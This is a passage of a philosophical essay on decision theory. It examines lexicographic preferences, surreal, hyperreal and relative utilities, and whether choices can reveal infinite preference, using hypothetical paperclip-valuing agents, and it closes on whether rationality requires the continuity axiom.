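This is good evidence that Kind Clippet could run her life in an orderly way. It doesn't show that many people should live like her and, according to the paper, lexicographic aims suit only cases where the aims can't be traded off.

Such cases can also involve familiar goods. In an example from McCarthy and colleagues, someone finds fame and love infinitely more valuable than money, so money only breaks ties. Bartha thinks ordinary moral preferences often have this structure. A person may regard murder as intolerable, and so refuse any chance of it in return for permissible benefits, while still ranking those benefits against one another. If these people are coherent, so is Kind Clippet. This doesn't settle whether rationality requires all of them to have continuous preferences.

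### Surreal utilities

Some philosophers would rather keep one number for each outcome and look for infinite numbers that behave better than ∞. Chen and Rubio's *Surreal Decisions* uses the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s.

Conway builds each number out of earlier ones. A left set and a right set of numbers define a new number between them, provided every member of the left set is less than every member of the right set. At the start there are no numbers, so both sets are empty, and { | } is 0. We can then form {0 | }, which is 1, and { | 0}, which is −1. The next step includes {0 | 1}, which is ½, and continuing eventually gives all the real numbers. It also gives {0, 1, 2, 3, … | }, a number greater than every whole number, which mathematicians write as ω. The number {0 | 1, ½, ¼, …} equals 1/ω and is infinitesimal, which means it is greater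 than 0 but smaller than every positive real number.

We can add, subtract, multiply and divide surreal numbers by the familiar rules. ω + 1 is greater than ω, half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω is 0. If the paperclip has utility ω and mankind's survival has utility 1, the two acts come out as follows:

- Act A: 0.50ω + 0.90
- Act B: 0.51ω + 0.10

B's expected utility is higher by 0.01ω − 0.80, which is positive because ω is greater than 80, so Kind Clippet chooses B. If two acts give her the same chance of a paperclip, the multiples of ω cancel and she chooses the act that gives mankind the better chance.

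Using ω also solves the other problems with ∞. A prize worth ω is better than any coin toss for it, so mixed strategies are no longer as good as wagering outright. If Clippet assigns ω to a paperclip and −ω to the room with the magnet, a gamble with a 0.9 chance of the paperclip and a 0.1 chance of the magnet is worth 0.8ω, and swapping the probabilities makes it worth −0.8ω. A stamp she wanted three times as much as the paperclip could be worth 3ω, and one she infinitely preferred to it could be worth ω².

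Chen and Rubio also prove a counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An agent's preferences can be represented by a surreal-valued expected utility exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity, and versions of independence and continuity that allow surreal probabilities. The proof follows the classical one.

Surreal probabilities fill the gap we found in Kind Clippet's preferences. No real-number chance of a paperclip was exactly as good to her as mankind's survival, but a chance of 1/ω is, because 1/ω × ω = 1. She therefore satisfies continuity when probabilities can be surreal, though she violates it when they must be real numbers.

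Chen and Rubio illustrate what an infinitesimal probability such as 1/ω would mean with an imaginary fair lottery, which has one ticket for every whole number and a prize of ten dollars. Somebody might strictly prefer taking a free ticket to refusing it, but be unwilling to pay any amount for it. If she values money in proportion to its amount, her confidence that the ticket will win must be above 0 and below every positive real number.

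If infinitesimal chances are allowed, Kind Clippet's choice can depend on whether she uses surreal utilities or compares pairs. Suppose that B improved her chance of a paperclip by only 1/(2ω), instead of by 0.01. With surreal utilities, the improvement would be worth ½, which is less than the 0.80 she would lose on mankind's side, so she would choose A. The agent who compares pairs would still choose B, if we let her consider such chances.

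Chen and Rubio acknowledge this limit. They describe Theresa, who values salvation infinitely more than money and gives probability 0.6 to Odin being the true god and 0.4 to Ra. No amount of money will persuade her to wager for Ra. But their theory implies that the Cult of Ra could bribe her if the gap between the two probabilities were a small enough infinitesimal. They cannot represent an agent who would refuse every bribe even then.

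### Hyperreal utilities

B also has a higher utility than A if we use the hyperreal numbers, which come from Abraham Robinson's work in the 1960s. We can picture one infinite hyperreal, H, as the sequence 1, 2, 3, and so on. One sequence counts as greater than another if it is greater at all but finitely many places. (For some pairs, each sequence is greater at infinitely many places, and the full construction has a further rule for those.) If the paperclip is worth H, then at place n act B is worth 0.51n + 0.10 and act A is worth 0.50n + 0.90. B is greater from place 81 onwards, so it has the higher utility.

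*Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg 2008) derives an expected utility theorem for the hyperreals almost immediately from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, using Robinson's transfer principle. By this principle, any statement of a suitable formal kind that is true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals, once we reinterpret its terms. Continuity again becomes a weaker condition, because the probabilities it requires may be infinitesimal.

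The theorem also requires, roughly, that a formula built from standard functions and hyperreal constants define the agent's preferences. The surreal version has no such condition. No formula of this kind can separate infinitesimal numbers from ordinary ones, so the theorem excludes preferences that depend on exactly which numbers are infinitesimal.

Herzberg also has an answer to Hájek's dilemma about salvation. He constructs a set of values containing the real numbers and an infinite value qI for every q greater than 0 and up to 1. These infinite values increase with q, but adding a finite number to any of them makes no difference. Salvation, worth I, is therefore better than a coin toss for it, and nothing finite can improve it. Hájek had thought this combination impossible. The construction suits a wagerer who is indifferent between all outcomes other than salvation, but not Kind Clippet,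 because 0.50I + 0.90 and 0.50I + 0.10 both equal 0.50I, so the values again don't reflect her concern for mankind.

### Why the order of addition doesn't matter

A commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that the order in which infinite ordinals are added can change the result. Ordinals describe things arranged in order, such as people in a queue, and ω describes an endless queue with a first person and no last. If one person joins at the front, the queue keeps the same shape, so 1 + ω = ω. If she stands behind everyone, the queue now has a last person, so ω + 1 is greater than ω. An agent who added utilities this way, with mankind worth 1 and a paperclip worth ω, would value mankind plus a paperclip at ω but a paperclip plus mankind at ω + 1.

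The objection is right about ordinal arithmetic, which Chen and Rubio also reject for decision theory. But surreal numbers, which include the ordinals, are added differently. Conway's rule for adding x and y treats the two alike. The left set of the sum contains each left member of x added to y and each left member of y added to x, and the right set is formed the same way from the right members. For 1 + ω, the left set contains 0 + ω along with 1 + 0, 1 + 1, 1 + 2 and so on, while the right set is empty. The sum is therefore the simplest number greater than ω, which is ω + 1, and adding in the other order gives the same answer.

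The objection is easier to answer for the other systems. Real addition is commutative, so by the transfer principle hyperreal addition is too. Pairs are added one place at a time, so (1, 0) + (0, 1) and (0, 1) + (1, 0) are both (1, 1).

### Relative utilities

Bartha keeps the familiar ∞ but uses it only to compare outcomes. His relative utility U(X, Y; Z) measures the value of X in units of Y, starting from a base point Z that is no better than either. For an ordinary agent, it equals (u(X) − u(Z)) / (u(Y) − u(Z)).

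For an agent who violates continuity, we have to find the relative utility U(X, Y; Z), which is a ratio, from her preferences between gambles. If X is worse than Y, we compare X with a gamble that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise. U(X, Y; Z) is the value of p at which she switches from preferring X to preferring the gamble. If X is better than Y, we swap the two and take the reciprocal. If she prefers every positive chance of X, with Z otherwise, to Y, the switch comes at 0 and we count the reciprocal as ∞. So the relative utility is infinite exactly when she infinitely prefers X to Y, relative to Z.

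Bartha recommends measuring everything against the best possible outcome. For Kind Clippet, the best outcome is that it has the paperclip and mankind survives, and the base-point is that neither happens.

| Outcome | Utility relative to the best outcome |
|---|---|
| Paperclip, and mankind survives | 1 |
| Paperclip alone | 1 |
| Mankind's survival alone | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |

The paperclip alone has a relative utility of 1 because she prefers it to any less-than-certain chance of having both the paperclip and mankind's survival. Mankind's survival alone has a relative utility of 0 because she prefers any chance of having both. An act's expected relative utility is therefore its chance of a paperclip, which is 0.50 for A and 0.51 for B.

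If we measured against mankind's survival instead, both acts would be worth ∞ and we again could not rank them. With the infinitely preferred prize as the unit, the calculation contains no infinities, and a larger chance of the prize is worth more. This gives Schlesinger's principle the systematic basis it lacked. Bartha proves that in a problem with finitely many acts and states, the best act always has the highest expected utility relative to the best outcome.

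But an act with the highest score may not be the best, because acts can tie. Acts worth (0.50, 0.90) and (0.50, 0.10) both score 0.50, although Kind Clippet prefers the first, which is better for mankind. Bartha breaks ties by discarding any act that another dominates, raising the base-point to roughly the worst outcome still possible, and calculating again.

This works in his examples about heaven and hell, but it may not help Kind Clippet. If neither act dominates the other and both might leave her with nothing, the base-point doesn't change and the acts remain tied. We can break the tie by choosing as the base-point a gamble with a 0.50 chance of a paperclip and no chance that mankind survives. Measured from there, the kinder act is worth nine times the other (0.90 against 0.10). The definition allows this, but we have to know which gamble to pick, and we would need a different one for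 acts that tied at 0.60.

### Which infinite number to use

An old complaint about infinite utilities is that any particular number looks arbitrary. Why should the paperclip be worth ω rather than 2ω or ω²? Hájek raised this worry about salvation, which was supposed to be the best possible thing. If salvation were worth ω, it would be infinitely less valuable than a good worth ω².

Chen and Rubio reply that giving an outcome a larger number doesn't make it better. If an apple is worth 1 and salvation ω, we could equally well assign ω to the apple and ω² to salvation without changing anything about the agent. An outcome swamps salvation only if the agent infinitely prefers it to salvation. Herzberg similarly traces the arbitrariness to the free choice of zero and unit in any utility function.

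This is a good answer to Hájek's worry, but it doesn't cover every choice we make about Kind Clippet. Suppose we leave mankind's survival at 1 and having neither good at 0, but raise the paperclip from ω to 2ω. This doubles the ratio between her two concerns, so it isn't just a change of zero or unit. Yet if every probability is a real number, all her preferences stay the same. The two versions of her disagree only about infinitesimal chances. One is indifferent between mankind's survival and a 1/ω chance of a paperclip, and the other between mankind's survival and a 1/(2ω) chance. Unless she has preferences about such chances, nothing in her mind or behaviour could make one number right and the other wrong.

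Lexicographic pairs avoid the problem, because we can multiply the paperclip number by any positive amount without changing what the pairs represent. Bartha's relative utilities avoid it too. The relative utility of the paperclip to mankind's survival is ∞, and he proves that an agent's preferences determine the function uniquely. His approach also adapts more easily to a new good that the agent infinitely prefers to everything else, because we would only have to add the new comparisons instead of adding another number to every outcome's pair.

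All three alternatives to Hausner's lists have been worked out mainly for finite problems. Chen and Rubio assume finitely many states, Herzberg's application to the wager uses finitely many basic outcomes, and Bartha's test requires finitely many acts and states. This limit would matter for the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many possible outcomes, but not for Kind Clippet, which has only four.

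The pair is the best of these representations for Kind Clippet. It requires only that she have preferences over ordinary lotteries, and it handles ties without a change of base-point. It also fits her description more closely than ω does. With surreal utilities, she would give up an infinitesimal part of her chance of a paperclip to save mankind, but her inventor described somebody who would help mankind only if it put the paperclip at no risk at all.

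## The case that no choice could reveal infinite utility

Hausner's lists show that an agent can put a paperclip ahead of mankind without contradicting herself, but not that anybody could find out that she does. The commenter who objected to Clippet thought nobody could, and that objection has a stronger form than the one about limited resources. We learn how much an agent wants something by seeing what she gives up for it. However long we watch, we see only finitely many choices, and in each she gives up something finite for a definite improvement in her chance of a paperclip. A large enough finite value for the paperclip would explain all of these choices, so calling the value infinite adds nothing to the explanation.

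The argument requires only that choices are our evidence about utility, not that utility is just a summary of choices. How well it works depends on which agent we apply it to.

### Clippet and the two ranks

Clippet cares only about whether she has a paperclip, so all outcomes fall into two ranks, and she judges an act only by its chance p of a paperclip. Suppose that she prefers higher chances to lower ones. If we give the paperclip utility 1 and its absence utility 0, an act's expected utility is p, so ranking acts by these finite expected utilities gives exactly her order of preference.

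Continuity can't fail for such an agent. Suppose three acts give her chances l, m and n of a paperclip, where l > m > n. A gamble that yields the first act with probability r, and the third otherwise, gives her a paperclip with probability rl + (1 − r)n. This equals m when r is (m − n)/(l − n), which is strictly between 0 and 1. She prefers the gamble to the middle act if r is higher than this, and the middle act if r is lower. For example, if the three chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, her preference switches at r = 0.625.

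An infinite preference requires at least three ranked outcomes: the prize, a lesser good, and something worse than both. Clippet has no lesser good to compare with a paperclip, so the commenter was right that calling her desire for one "infinite" adds no information about her.

But the commenter offered two finite agents as Clippet's equals, and only the one with utilities 1 and 0 is her equal. The other values the paperclip vastly more than all her other concerns combined, but those concerns will still decide her choice when two acts give the same chance of a paperclip. That makes her a rival to Kind Clippet. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, make the same distinction between a dominant preference, which concerns one attribute and ignores the rest, and a lexicographic one. They separate the two by strong monotonicity, the condition that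 improving any attribute while leaving the others alone makes an alternative better. Kind Clippet meets this condition and Clippet doesn't, because only Kind Clippet welcomes a better chance for mankind when her own chance of a paperclip stays the same.

An agent whose paperclip has the literal value ∞ is indifferent between a 0.99 chance of it and a 0.01 chance. If we saw her take the 0.01 chance over the 0.99 chance, we would know that her utilities were not 1 and 0, but we would have no evidence against ∞. The only thing she can't do is choose an act with no chance of a paperclip when another act offers some chance, and an agent with utilities 1 and 0 can't do that either. So the literal ∞ rules out fewer choices than the finite description does, and the complaint that it predicts very little is fair.

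### A finite match for any record

Kind Clippet has the third rank that an infinite preference needs. But an agent who gives the paperclip a finite value W and mankind's survival the value 1 would also choose B over A if W were above 80, because she would gain 0.01W and lose 0.80. So when we see somebody choose B, we can infer only that her W, if she has one, is at least 80.

The same thing happens with any finite list of choices. Suppose each of Kind Clippet's choices is between two acts, since a choice among several acts amounts to several such comparisons. Let d be how much the act she chooses raises her chance of a paperclip, compared with the other act, and let e be how much it raises mankind's chance of survival, where e may be negative. The finite agent makes the same choice whenever Wd + e is greater than 0.

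- If d is 0, W drops out, and both agents go by what is better for mankind.
- If d is greater than 0, then e is at worst −1, because mankind's chance can't fall by more than that. So Wd + e is greater than 0 whenever W is greater than 1/d.

Since the list is finite, d has a smallest non-zero value, and any W above 1 divided by that value matches Kind Clippet on every choice in the list. If the smallest non-zero difference in the chance of a paperclip is 0.001, any W above 1,000 will do.

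In this proof we choose W after seeing the list. If we have to fix W first, we can always find a choice that separates the two agents. For any W of 1 or more, offer them these acts:

- a paperclip with probability 0.5 + 1/(2W), and no chance that mankind survives
- a paperclip with probability 0.5, and the certainty that mankind survives

The first act's better chance of a paperclip is worth W × 1/(2W), or ½, to the finite agent. Mankind's survival is worth 1, so she chooses the second act. Kind Clippet chooses the first. For a W of 1,000 the two chances of a paperclip differ by 0.0005, and for a W of a billion they differ by half a billionth. (An agent whose W is below 1 simply prefers mankind's survival alone to the paperclip alone.)

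Kind Clippet's inventor was therefore right that Clippet behaves differently from every agent with finite utilities, and the commenter was right that a finite list of what she has done could never show this. An endless list could, but nobody can finish one. It would show her giving up 0.80 of mankind's chance for an extra 0.01 chance of a paperclip, then for an extra 0.001, then 0.0001, and so on without end, and no finite W would fit.

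### Whether the infinite hypothesis predicts anything

Suppose that Kind Clippet chooses A. She has given up a 0.01 chance of a paperclip for mankind's sake, and that one choice refutes the hypothesis that she infinitely prefers the paperclip. It doesn't refute the hypothesis that she has *some* finite W, which is consistent with either choice. The infinite hypothesis thus makes the definite prediction that she will take the better chance of a paperclip, however small the improvement and however much mankind loses. It rules out more records of choices than the finite hypothesis does, because every record it allows also fits some finite W, as do many of the records it rules out.

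Dale (2022), in *The Model Theory of Falsification*, counts a theory as falsifiable if some finite collection of observations would rule it out, and gives an example from mechanics with the same structure. Suppose we record the positions, velocities and accelerations of some particles at finitely many times. If some smooth motion fits the data, some law of force fits them too, so no such record can refute the claim that the particles obey some Newtonian law. The claim that a particle has *no* force acting on it is much easier to refute, because two observations fix a straight line and any later observation off that line refutes the claim. But however many observations fall on the line, a force too weak or too brief for us to notice may still have acted. The claim that a particle is free of forces is still meaningful, and it is hard to see why claims of infinite preference should have to meet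 a stricter standard.

Continuity is the assumption that cannot be tested. It requires that the agent prefer mankind's survival to some small enough chance of a paperclip, but it doesn't specify how small. She can therefore choose the chance of a paperclip in every test so far and still satisfy continuity, because she might choose mankind's survival at a smaller chance. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) quotes a similar remark by the economists Köbberling and Wakker, who think that continuity's main empirical meaning is that a suitable amount of one good can always make up for a change in another, and that nobody has clearly identified what else it implies for finite sets of data.

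Dale proves something stronger about a related condition called separability. An agent's preferences are separable if there is a countable set of alternatives such that, whenever she prefers one thing to another, some member of the set ranks between them or level with one of them. Preferences must be separable to be represented by a real-valued utility function, and Kind Clippet's are not, because her ranking has uncountably many gaps. But if a finite set of observations fits a theory of preference written in first-order logic, it also fits a version of the theory with only countably many alternatives. Preferences in that version are trivially separable, because the set of all alternatives is itself a countable set that meets the definition. So finite observations can never count against separability. The theorem is about rankings and doesn't mention mixing lotteries, so it parallels the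 argument about W but doesn't replace it.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dale quotes, takes this as a reason to assume separability freely. He thinks the assumption has no empirical content and is only "a price we have to pay" for using a convenient mathematical model. That is reasonable advice for an economist summarising data, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true of the agent. If we describe Kind Clippet with a W of 1,000, we fit her past choices, but we will be wrong about her when somebody offers her a 0.0005 chance of a paperclip in exchange for mankind.

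Her choices could also give us some support for the infinite hypothesis. Suppose an observer starts by giving it a probability of 1%. He gives the other 99% to finite values of W, and thinks that if W is finite, the chance that it exceeds w is 1/w for any w of at least 1. When she chooses B, he can rule out every W below 80, and the probability of the infinite hypothesis rises to about 45%. If she then takes the paperclip in a choice where a finite agent would need a W above 10,000, it rises to about 99%. If she keeps choosing this way as he offers smaller and smaller improvements, he can get as close to certainty as he likes, though he never reaches it. Another observer might think the phrase "infinite preference" is meaningless and give the hypothesis zero probability. No choice would change that observer's mind, but that is because the starting probability was zero.

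### Surveys that find no trade-offs

The finite-data problem arises in research on health care preferences. Researchers ask people to choose between treatments or states of health that differ in several attributes, and some respondents always choose the option that is better in one particular attribute. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* notes that such answers reveal nothing about the rate at which a person would trade one attribute for another. These respondents may choose as they do because the survey never offered them enough of anything else. Such surveys typically ask eight to twelve questions, so a moderate finite weight on the favoured attribute could easily explain all the answers.

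In *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, participants thought aloud while comparing states of mental well-being. Six participants considered only the attributes that mattered most to them, which the study describes as a violation of continuity. Their choices alone can't support that description, because they never faced an endless series of shrinking differences. What they said while choosing may support it better, but people also ignore attributes to save effort. The overview *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* says that researchers usually can't tell whether a refusal to trade is a real preference or a shortcut.

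Goswami and colleagues point out that many everyday choices never test continuity. They compared two Samsung phones, one costing about $480 and the other about $600. The more expensive phone had twice the storage and a better camera. A buyer who puts price first takes the cheaper phone, and would still take it if the price of the other fell slightly. She would reveal a lexicographic preference if she refused to pay one extra cent for a much better camera, but shops don't offer that choice.

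### Exact ties

Kind Clippet's choices also have to differ from Clippet's. Accepting even tiny improvements in the chance of a paperclip separates her from agents with finite utilities, but Clippet accepts every such improvement too. They differ only when two acts give *exactly* the same chance of a paperclip. Kind Clippet then chooses the act that is better for mankind, while Clippet is indifferent.

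Cata objected that real acts never tie, because everything Kind Clippet does slightly affects her chance of a paperclip. If chances can take any value between 0 and 1, an exact tie is an extraordinary coincidence. If we plotted every pair of acts on a square, with one act's chance of a paperclip on each axis, the ties would all lie on the diagonal, which has no area. And if two acts looked equal to her, she would have reason to keep calculating, because any difference she found would matter more to her than mankind.

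The simplest reply is to offer her a lottery whose terms give her the same chance of a paperclip whatever she chooses. A machine draws a ball to decide whether she gets one, and she presses one of two buttons. Neither button affects the draw, but one protects mankind. The terms have to cover everything that could affect her paperclip, including mankind, since people make paperclips and sometimes take them. Expected utility depends on the agent's own probabilities, which can be equal even if the buttons' physical effects are not. She might doubt the terms or suspect that pressing the left button disturbs the machine, but if she has no idea which button is more likely to disturb it, she may reasonably give both the same chance.

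A second reply is that no real agent has infinitely precise probabilities. Suppose that Kind Clippet rounds chances to three decimal places. Ties are then common, so her concern for mankind often decides what she does, which makes her easy to tell from Clippet. But the smallest non-zero difference between two chances is now 0.001, so an agent with finite utilities who rounds in the same way and has a W above 1,000 would make the same choice as her in every possible case. To differ from both Clippet and the finite agent, Kind Clippet needs chances that can differ by as little as we like and are sometimes exactly equal, which the stipulated lottery provides.

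Limited precision can also mean that she treats two chances as equal whenever they are too close for her to tell apart. This is not the same as rounding, and it has a worse result. Suppose that she can't detect differences smaller than 0.01, and that she faces these acts:

| | Chance of a paperclip | Chance that mankind survives |
|---|---|---|
| Act C | 0.500 | 0.90 |
| Act D | 0.508 | 0.50 |
| Act E | 0.516 | 0.10 |

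She prefers C to D because their chances of a paperclip look equal to her and C is better for mankind, and she prefers D to E for the same reason. But the chances for C and E differ by 0.016, which she can detect, so she prefers E to C. Her preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, so she is no longer an example of someone who violates only continuity. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied a rule of this kind in 1969, using gambles that differed in the chance of winning and the size of the prize. According to Goswami and colleagues, he found evidence of intransitive choices, though later experiments haven't settled the matter.

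The box with no paperclips was another attempt to produce a tie. The reply that Kind Clippet would break out is correct if she gives escape any positive probability, because she will then choose whatever makes escape most likely. The box produces a tie only if nothing she does inside it changes her chance of getting out, which we again have to stipulate. If we stipulate that, the box doesn't need to be empty. A paperclip on a high shelf with a fixed 0.50 chance of falling into her hands would also produce a tie.

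Cata's objection therefore shows that we may never come across evidence that would distinguish Kind Clippet from Clippet, but not that there couldn't be any. Even if we observed a perfect tie, we would still have to work out what her choice meant.

### What a choice shows about indifference

Suppose Kind Clippet must choose between a kind act, with chances (0.50, 0.90), and an unkind one, with chances (0.50, 0.10). The first chances are tied, so she takes the kind act. Clippet might take it too, because she has to do something and doesn't care which. An agent who takes the unkind act therefore isn't Kind Clippet, but an agent who takes the kind act could be either.

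Some Austrian-school economists deny that this problem exists. *Choice and Indifference* (2010) quotes Murray Rothbard's claim that "indifference can never be demonstrated by action" because every choice expresses a definite preference, and a person who was indifferent between two things couldn't choose between them. On that view, Clippet would acquire a preference for mankind's survival simply by pressing one button instead of the other. The paper's counterexample is a mother who sees her two sons drowning and can reach only one. She loves them equally but will save one, because she prefers saving either to losing both. Her choice shows that she considers saving that son no worse than saving the other. To learn whether she was indifferent, we have to consider what she would have done in other circumstances.

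Many economists deal with the problem by assuming that an indifferent agent will choose at random, or leave the decision to somebody else, so that repeated choices will reveal her indifference. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, objects that she has no reason to do either. If she doesn't mind which act she performs, she may as well perform the same one every time. Clippet could habitually press the button that protects mankind, and then she would make the same choice as Kind Clippet at every tie.

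A better test comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). If a person is indifferent between two acts, adding an arbitrarily small bonus to either one should make her choose it. If she strictly prefers one, a small enough bonus on the other won't change her mind. Savage wasn't fully satisfied with the test, because it assumes the tester knows what counts as a small bonus, but he liked the alternative of asking people to introspect even less.

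Danan turns the test into a theorem. He distinguishes an agent's tastes from her behaviour and assumes that she always chooses what she strictly likes better. When she likes two things equally, he puts no restriction on her behaviour, which he calls indifferent selection. He also assumes that her tastes are continuous, meaning that small changes in the alternatives don't reverse a strict liking, and nonsatiated, meaning roughly that close to any alternative there is another she likes better. Given these assumptions, her behaviour uniquely determines her tastes. If an arbitrarily small bonus can reverse a strict choice, that choice is a case of indifferent selection.

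One of Danan's examples closely resembles Kind Clippet. An agent choosing between bundles of two goods always takes the bundle with the larger total or, when the totals are equal, the bundle with more of the first good. Her tastes might match her behaviour exactly. Alternatively, she might like all bundles equally and choose by an arbitrary rule, or she might care only about the total and use the first good to break ties. Continuity rules out tastes that match her behaviour exactly, and nonsatiation rules out liking all bundles equally, so by Danan's theorem she cares only about the total.

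### The bonus test on Clippet and Kind Clippet

We apply the test by keeping the kind act at (0.50, 0.90) and adding different bonuses to the unkind act. The table also shows a finite agent with a W of 1,000.

| Bonus added to the unkind act | Clippet | Kind Clippet | Finite agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | Kind act | Kind act |
| 0.001 more chance of a paperclip | Unkind act | Unkind act | Unkind act |
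| 0.0005 more chance of a paperclip | Unkind act | Unkind act | Kind act |
| 0.01 more chance for mankind | Either | Kind act | Kind act |

If the bonus is a better chance of a paperclip, the test works on the finite agent. She gives up the kind act for an extra 0.001, which is worth 1 to her, but not for an extra 0.0005, which is worth less than the 0.80 she would lose. The test therefore correctly shows that she strictly prefers the kind act. Kind Clippet gives up the kind act for any bonus, so Savage's test wrongly counts her as indifferent between the two acts. It fails because no improvement in her chance of a paperclip is a small bonus to her, a weakness Savage noticed.

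A better chance for mankind is a small bonus to Kind Clippet, so offering it gives the right answer about her. She sticks to the kind act until the bonus on the other act reaches 0.80. But a better chance for mankind isn't a bonus to Clippet, so it gives her no reason to choose either act. If she habitually breaks ties in mankind's favour, she will make all the same choices as Kind Clippet.

Danan's theorem doesn't avoid this problem, because its assumptions settle the question before we look at any choices. We can leave aside the extreme chances of 0 and 1, where nothing better or nothing worse may be available. If we apply the theorem to all the other acts, it assigns Kind Clippet the tastes of Clippet and treats her concern for mankind as a tie-breaker, because her actual tastes are discontinuous and the assumptions exclude them. If we apply it only to acts with a 0.50 chance of a paperclip,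 it assigns her a real concern for mankind. Her tastes are continuous within that group, but the assumptions now exclude Clippet, who likes all the acts in the group equally and so violates nonsatiation.

A bonus that both agents valued less than a paperclip would work better. Suppose each also likes chocolate, with the same low priority that Kind Clippet gives to mankind. When two acts tied on paperclips, Clippet would now choose whichever came with a piece of chocolate, even if her habit had been to protect mankind. Kind Clippet would give up a small enough piece for mankind's sake. We could tell them apart, although Clippet would no longer have only one concern. There would also be a practical limit on how small the pieces could be. Danan makes the same point about money, since nobody can offer an infinitely small sum, and recommends a small one as an approximation. If Clippet kept choosing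 the kind act whatever bonus we added to the other, someone who thinks preferences are only patterns of choice would say she had become Kind Clippet. On Danan's distinction between tastes and behaviour, she might still not care about mankind.

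## Whether rationality requires continuity

Kind Clippet violates continuity and no other axiom, so whether she is irrational depends on whether rationality requires continuity. In the standard test case, you prefer gaining a penny to gaining nothing, and gaining nothing to dying. Continuity then requires that you prefer some gamble between the penny and death to gaining nothing. This means you must be willing to risk your life for a penny if the risk is small enough.

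Nearly everybody does something like risking death for a penny, though many people's first reaction is that they never would. Francis's *Summary*, an outline of a paper on tiny probabilities, gives the example of walking to the shops. A car might kill you on the way, but it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper. If you would cross a quiet road to buy the same milk for a penny less, you have accepted the gamble. On this reading, people who refuse it have not grasped how small a risk can be.

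On the other reading, our willingness to cross roads shows that most of us satisfy continuity in this case, but it doesn't show that refusing to cross would be a mistake in reasoning. Someone who put her survival above everything else couldn't simply stay at home, because people die at home too. She would have to find the course of action with the least risk of death and give up everything else for it. Her life would be miserable, but each choice would follow from what she cares about most, and it is hard to find a mistake in her reasoning.

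### The socks and the lamp

Academian (2010) defends the second reading in the LessWrong essay *VNM expected utility theory*, calling continuity the biggest shortcoming of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as a standard of rationality. If you prefer green socks to red ones, continuity requires you to give up some small chance of immortality to get the green ones. Academian thinks you could refuse and still be rational.

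A commenter called Unknowns replied that the refusal is harder to keep up than it looks. You can hold that immortality is infinitely more important than socks only if no third thing is comparable with both, and no chain of things connects them. The same is true of the penny. Suppose you would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid losing £1,000, and a one-in-200,000 risk of losing £1,000 to gain a penny. By independence, we can replace the loss of £1,000 in the second gamble with the one-in-a-million risk of death, which you prefer. You have now accepted a one-in-200-billion risk of death for an almost certain penny.

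So most people who say they would refuse the penny at any risk are inconsistent, because their other preferences commit them to accepting it. We can show this using only transitivity and independence. Kind Clippet isn't inconsistent in this way, because she has only four possible outcomes and nothing she cares about connects mankind's survival to a paperclip by finite steps.

Academian answered with an example much like hers. An AI's primary goal is to make a certain light as bright as possible, and its secondary goal is to bring the light's colour closer to red. It will not give up any brightness for a redder light. Academian asked whether the AI is necessarily irrational, and whether a human with the same preferences would be. Unknowns conceded that a perfect AI could have such values without being inconsistent, but thought it would ignore the colour completely.

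Another commenter, Liron, called such values "normatively irrational", meaning that they make an AI less effective at achieving its goals. Suppose an AI infinitely prefers A to B, and somebody hands it a wrapped box with B inside. Liron argued that the AI would not bother to open the box, because it would do better to flap its arms in the hope that the moving air might raise the chance of A by one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰). This resembles Cata's objection about ties, and Academian gave a familiar reply, that a real agent's probabilities may be too coarse to register the difference. Liron answered that precision doesn't matter, because the lower goal stops affecting decisions and including it in the theory has no benefit.

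Liron's example shows how little the secondary goal may affect the AI's choices, but it doesn't show that the AI is bad at getting what it wants. The AI leaves the box closed because it prefers the extra chance of A. We can call that ineffective only if we give B some weight against A, and the AI gives it none. A designer who wanted both A and B would have good reason not to build this AI, but the problem would be that the AI's goals didn't match the designer's.

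### Money pumps

An argument for continuity would be more convincing if it showed that Kind Clippet does badly by her own standards. Decision theorists have used money pumps to try to show this about agents who violate each axiom. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something she could have kept for free.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor whose preferences violate transitivity. A university has offered him a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more, so he slips the dean $20 to exchange the contracts. He then gives the dean another $20 for an associate professorship at $5,500, which he prefers because it is more prestigious and pays only a little less. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason, so he pays $20 more to get it back, which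 leaves him with his original contract and $60 poorer.

A professor who foresaw this would refuse one of the trades. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the professor with the full professorship and end the matter. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer the associate post in exchange, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. The professor can predict that he would accept the assistant post if the dean offered it. At the second offer, therefore, he would be choosing between the associate post and the assistant post, and he would take the associate post. So at the first offer he is choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. He prefers the full professorship minus $20, so he pays, although he could have kept the post for nothing by refusing every offer.

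A similar scheme exploits agents who violate independence. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, but prefers a coin toss between coffee and cake to one between tea and cake. She holds a ticket for the coffee-or-cake toss. Before the toss, a trader offers to leave the ticket as it is for a penny. If she refuses and the coin lands on coffee, he will offer her tea instead, and she will accept. Refusing therefore gives her the tea-or-cake toss, which she likes less than the coffee-or-cake toss minus a penny. So however the coin lands, she will have paid a penny for a ticket she already had.

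Critics have objected that an agent could plan to refuse all the offers and stick to the plan. Gustafsson replies that if the agent still prefers to accept the last offer when it comes, refusing it would be irrational. He adds that if she has changed her preferences to avoid the loss, that suggests something was wrong with the old ones.

### An argument that is almost a money pump

Gustafsson considers the money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling. For continuity, he finds only an argument that is "almost" a money pump.

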